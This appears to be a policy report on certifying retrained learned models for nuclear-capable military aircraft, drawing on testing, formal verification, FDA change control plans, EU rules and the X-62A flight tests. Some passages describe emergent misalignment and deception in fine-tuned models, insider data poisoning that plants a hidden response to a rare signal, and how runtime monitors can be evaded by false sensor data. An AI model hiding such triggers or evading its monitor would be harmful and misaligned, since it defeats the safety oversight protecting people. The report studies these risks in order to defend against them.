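A fixed set of test cases gives a fair comparison between versions and reliably catches any case in the set that an earlier version passed and a new one fails. Developers could require every new version, whatever its average accuracy, to recognize all the radars on a list of the most dangerous ones.

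A test suite that checks a fixed list of behaviors can miss changes outside that list. The standard test for emergent misalignment has only eight questions. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on it, meaning no bad answers, although broader tests showed a clear increase in discriminatory answers. Models trained on wrong answers to mathematics problems also scored 0.00, despite a larger increase in deception.

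Repeated use weakens a suite too, so an independent team would need a steady supply of new, secret cases.

#### Limited input ranges

If a model has few possible inputs, engineers can test all of them instead of relying on statistics. A model that takes two numbers of eight bits each has 65,536 possible inputs. At 5 milliseconds each, testing them all takes about five and a half minutes. With three numbers it takes 23 hours, and with four about 249 days, though a very small network would run much faster.

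This could suit a model that chooses between navigation sources using a few coarse quality scores. A conventional program could reject any input outside the tested range. The method would not suit a model that reads raw radio signals, because these may contain thousands of numbers.

#### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a network obeys a stated rule for every input in a range, which can contain more inputs than anyone could test. For example, the rule might be that the model's answer stays the same if each measurement of a recorded radar pulse changes by up to 1%. One common method calculates the highest and lowest values each layer could produce. If these ranges are too wide to settle the question, the program divides the problem into smaller parts and tries again.

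Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call this verification an open problem. Each task has a time limit, and a tool that runs out of time has proved nothing either way. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a borderline case may come out differently on the aircraft's hardware. A certifier would want a proof that accounts for the aircraft's own processor.

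Retraining also makes it harder to reuse proofs about a network. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains that even small changes to the weights can alter which parts of a network become active, so work done to verify the old version may no longer be valid.

Differential verification avoids some of this by analysing both versions together and proving a limit on how far their outputs can differ. Suppose that analysing two identical networks separately shows only that each output lies between 0 and 1. On that evidence, the outputs could differ by as much as 1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) demonstrates on a small example that tracking the difference from layer to layer can prove it is exactly zero. *SimCert* (2026), which covers compressed networks, reports tighter limits when the two sets of weights are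 similar. The method should therefore work best after light retraining.

If two versions of a model are proven to behave alike, the new one also keeps the old one's mistakes. When engineers retrain a model to recognize a new radar, its answers to some signals have to change. They would need to specify which signals may get a new answer and prove that the answers to all others stay the same, but it is hard to describe "signals from the new radar" as a precise mathematical range.

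## Can model updates be approved without repeating the whole certification?

US regulators already let some medical companies retrain approved models without a new application, because the regulators approved that kind of change in advance. US test pilots have flown with learned controllers that engineers changed between flights, with a safety system ready to take over. Either approach could speed up updates to a model that only advises an F-35 pilot, but neither would be enough, as it stands, for a model that affects a Critical Signal.

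### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much the same problem as the Air Force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A significant change normally needs a new application. In 2022 Congress let manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in their applications. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again.

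The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes and how often it expects to make them. It also states whether all devices will get the same version, and whether people or software will install it.
2. **Modification protocol.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
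3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and shows how the protocol limits the risks.

The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps these three parts. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorized plan may no longer be able to sell the device legally.

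Test data must stay separate from training data and should generally come from different hospitals or other sites. If a new version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. The manufacturer may retest only if the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

The manufacturer should also compare each new version with the original device and with the version it replaces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alarm detects 90% of emergencies and each update may lose up to two percentage points. If testers compared each version only with its predecessor, five updates could reduce detection to 80% without failing a test. Also comparing each version with the original would keep detection at or above 88%.

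#### What a plan covers

The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for patients who become unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms, if the alarm still detects nearly as many emergencies | Claiming to predict instability before it starts |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on a new smartphone whose camera meets the plan's specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
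| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, if the manufacturer judges the results against a different reference standard |

In the alarm example, the retrained model gained a useful ability by accident. The manufacturer has to apply again before advertising that ability, because the plan had no method for testing predictions. Changing the plan itself will generally require a new application too.

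The FDA will also consider plans in which software installs updates automatically, even continuously as a device learns from new data. It suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries on such changes.

#### Who uses the plans

Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung disease without surgery, is one device that was updated under a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. Developers made sure that no patient's data appeared in more than one dataset, and checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse for particular groups of patients.

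Such plans are still rare. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had one. The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and concluded that unidentified barriers remain.

The figure may be low because the FDA's final guidance came out only in December 2024, or because some manufacturers did not intend to retrain their models, so it does not show that the plans work badly. It also does not show how safe the updates made under those plans were, because it counts only the plans.

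### Foreseen changes under European rules

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Under *Article 43*, a change to a system that continues to learn after release does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* adds that the first assessment must have covered the change.

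This exception appears to cover only models that adapt by themselves. But the Act's definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment, so a model that engineers retrain and reload could also qualify.

The Act is less precise than the FDA's guidance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail a provider must give about future changes. For seven of the eight areas the Act lists as high-risk, the provider also carries out the assessment without an outside body. A company could therefore describe future changes broadly and then approve them itself, which would defeat the purpose of independent verification in a nuclear programme.

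The exception has little track record because the EU has postponed the main high-risk obligations until December 2027 at the earliest. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* also amended parts of the Act in July 2026. The Commission notes that its web page for Article 43 does not yet include the amendments, so the final wording of the exception may differ.

A proposed reform would add change control plans to the EU's separate law on medical devices. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost and paperwork of reassessment now often lead manufacturers to sell models that never change. The plans would help only with changes a manufacturer can anticipate when applying for approval, and anticipating changes is often difficult for a new kind of system.

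#### Aircraft

Civil aviation keeps its own approval system under the 2026 amendments (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules, but the exception for foreseen changes is in a different section of the Act. Aircraft manufacturers therefore probably cannot use it unless aviation rules adopt a similar exception.

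The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover AI that assists people and AI that works jointly with them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply these general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

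EASA's earlier guidance on machine learning covered models that developers finish training before use and freeze at approval, but excluded models that learn in service. A developer could retrain a frozen model on the ground and submit it as a new version. The US Air Force takes a similar position on nuclear software, although civil regulators do not have to consider the accidental release of a nuclear weapon.

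### Would advance approval satisfy nuclear surety?

The Air Force does not have to follow either set of rules, because FDA plans apply to medical devices and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. It could still borrow the idea. Attachment 2 of its software manual, which allows frequent updates to separated, non-critical software, already resembles it.

An FDA plan limits what may change and sets how well the result must perform. Attachment 2 limits where in the aircraft changes may be made, and its tests check whether those changes could disturb the nuclear functions. The two would work well together for a model like the one that identifies radars in Lockheed Martin's Project Overwatch.

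Attachment 2 would keep the model separate from Critical Signals. A change control plan could let engineers retrain it on new radars, as long as every version still recognized the most dangerous known radars. Engineers would need a new approval to add another type of sensor or send the model's output to navigation software.

#### Accepting a margin of error

A plan for nuclear-critical software would be much harder to justify, partly because FDA plans can accept a small loss in one area for a gain in another. With the invented numbers above, the original alarm would detect 900 of every 1,000 emergencies, and a retrained version could detect 880 and still pass. The retrained version could be better overall if it gave far fewer false alarms, since nurses may respond more slowly to an alarm that is usually wrong. In a nuclear release system, no other improvement could make up for more frequent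 unauthorized commands.

Nuclear certification accepts some risk, so a nuclear plan could let a model's accuracy vary while requiring proof that every version's output stays within fixed limits.

This would answer the objection for any safety property that engineers can prove. For the rest, they would have to rely on testing, and ruling out very rare faults takes millions of tests.

#### Sabotage

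Under an FDA plan, the manufacturer retrains the model, tests it and releases it. The FDA reviews the method in advance but not each result, and it does not intend to review completed changes again when the manufacturer next applies.

A cross-check analysis, by contrast, has to consider possible sabotage by someone at the developer. An insider who knew the approved tests could add training examples that changed the model's response to one rare signal without changing any test result.

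The Air Force could reduce this risk by having an independent team carry out the plan. The team would control the training data, repeat the training and test each version on secret cases. Updates could still be approved faster than under a full certification, because the Safety Center would already have agreed on what evidence it needed.

This would make sabotage by the developer much harder, but it could miss a hidden response that none of the secret cases triggered. Misleading enemy signals could also end up in the training data, so the independent team would need to check both where the data came from and how the developer used it.

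#### Learning from failures in service

FDA plans also depend on follow-up after release. Manufacturers should monitor how well an updated device works, and may plan for a return to an earlier version. Monitoring is difficult even in medicine. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's adverse event database does not capture gradual declines in performance, because they are not reportable events.

The Air Force would have even less evidence from real use than a medical regulator has, because its crews can practise nuclear procedures but do not drop live nuclear bombs in peacetime. A fault in a retrained model might therefore stay hidden until the first real mission, so the Air Force would need stronger evidence than the regulator before approving it for use.

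### How a fixed monitor works

Another approach is to certify a runtime monitor that can stop the model. A runtime monitor is a small program or device that checks a more complex system while it operates. If the monitor stays fixed and can prevent every dangerous result, whatever the model does, engineers can change the model without certifiers having to predict everything a new version might do.

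If doing nothing is safe, the monitor can simply block a bad output. An aircraft in flight needs continuous control, so the monitor there has to hand over to a simpler backup controller:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates whether the backup could still keep the aircraft within its safety limits after that command.
3. If so, the command goes through.
4. If not, the backup takes control and returns the aircraft to a safe condition.

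The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit. Suppose the limit is a minimum altitude. Let *v* be the fastest descent the aircraft could reach before the backup takes over, *t* the delay before it does, and *a* the upward acceleration it can then produce. The height the aircraft needs to recover is at most:

*h* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

An aircraft descending at 100 metres per second falls 20 metres during a 0.2-second delay, then another 125 metres while an upward acceleration of 40 metres per second squared stops the descent. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup at least 145 metres above the minimum altitude, plus a margin for errors in the altitude reading.

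The formula does not include the model's weights, so the calculation would still hold if engineers loaded a version that always commanded the aircraft to fly into the ground. The calculation would fail if the altitude sensor were wrong, the backup did not work, or the learned controller could bypass the monitor. Certifiers would therefore concentrate on those parts.

### The X-62A tests

The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement on the X-62A, a modified F-16 used to test autonomous control in flight. Calspan's *X-62A completes first successful VSS flight* describes how the aircraft keeps its original flight control computer and runs the test software alongside it. A safety pilot is always aboard and can disengage the test system, as can the aircraft itself if it detects unsafe commands.

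Engineers train the learned controllers, which they call agents, in simulation and then compare their behaviour with real flights. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the safety trip system was key to the pace of testing. The team could update agents using flight data and fly the new ones within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. After the first two such flights, Breaking Defense reported that the aircraft could test software from any organization or company in this way.

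In less than a year, the X-62A VISTA teams went from installing the first live AI agents to staging the first dogfight between an AI-controlled aircraft and a human pilot. In that time they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. I-Connect007's *U.S. Air Force Secretary Kendall Flies in AI-Piloted X-62A VISTA* gives the same figures from a Lockheed Martin announcement, but both Edwards and Lockheed Martin took part in the programme.

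The changes averaged almost 4,800 lines per flight, but this does not show how often engineers retrained the agents. Retraining changes an agent's weights, which are not lines of code, and some of the changes may have been to conventional software around the agents. The figures also do not separate changes to the agents from any changes to the safety limits, which would have to stay fixed under the approach described here.

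The tests are good evidence that engineers can change flight-critical software quickly when a proven system can take over. But a trained pilot was also watching for trouble, so the tests are weak evidence that a monitor would be enough by itself. An F-35A's only pilot could not watch a learned controller as closely during combat. Twenty-one flights are also far too few to show that a dangerous failure is rare.

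The Air Force Test Center's later *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades* describes tests of enhanced safety rules meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users. The same test series put another company's autonomous agent on the aircraft. A fixed monitor would be particularly useful for such an agent, since the Air Force could limit the agent's behaviour without fully understanding how it works.

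### Could a monitor protect a nuclear function?

For much of the nuclear mission, doing nothing is the safe response. A monitor could block a command to prearm the bomb unless the pilot had consented, and block its release unless the earlier steps were complete. If every route to the weapon went through the monitor, even a badly retrained model could not prearm the bomb by itself.

Engineers would have to design the monitor so that it could stop a command to prearm the weapon but could never stop or delay the Safing Command, which makes the weapon safe.

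#### Wrong targets and false readings

A monitor can enforce only rules that engineers can express in terms of what it measures. For example, it could reject coordinates outside an authorized area. But if that area contained both a military headquarters and a hospital one kilometre away, the monitor would still accept the coordinates if the model chose the hospital instead of the headquarters.

False readings cause a similar problem. Suppose a model decides how far to trust satellite navigation, and the monitor compares the resulting position with an inertial system's estimate. Suppose also that the inertial estimate may drift by up to one kilometre an hour. After two hours, the monitor has to allow a difference of two kilometres or it will sometimes reject a correct position. If the inertial system has drifted very little, an enemy sending false satellite signals could shift the aircraft's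 calculated position by almost two kilometres without triggering the monitor.

A monitor can sometimes get the right answer from a separate source instead of computing it. Before takeoff, planners could store the approved target coordinates in protected memory, and the monitor could reject any others. A second navigation source, such as a radar that compares the ground below with a stored map, could reduce the permitted position error.

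Stored coordinates would reliably stop a model on the aircraft from substituting another target, but they would not help if planners had approved the wrong one. The radar check would help against false satellite signals but would add software that needs certification. As a monitor drew on more sources, it would lose its main advantage of being small enough to check thoroughly. If it needed its own learned model to recognize a target, certifiers would again have to certify a learned model.

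#### The Air Force's rules on inputs

A monitor that controlled Critical Signals would be nuclear-critical and would need a cross-check analysis. That analysis would be reasonable to require for one small component that rarely changes. But the model has to send data to the monitor, which would break Attachment 2's rule on one-way data flow. Even with an excellent monitor, the program office could not use continuous delivery for the model.

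This rule is justified because a faulty model could send a message too long for the memory set aside for it, or so many messages that the monitor would react late to the pilot. Either fault could affect the monitor even if its safety rules were correct.

Engineers could remove much of this risk by making the connection very simple. Suppose the monitor reads one 16-bit message at fixed intervals and ignores everything else. Testers could then try every possible message. If the monitor also kept no record of earlier messages, they would not have to test sequences of messages. They would still need to check its response in every relevant state of the aircraft and weapon.

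With evidence like that, a program office could make a credible case for a deviation from the one-way rule, at least for a model whose output could only prevent a weapon release. Each retrained version would still need reliability tests, since it might block a release by mistake. No public document shows that the Safety Center has approved such a deviation.
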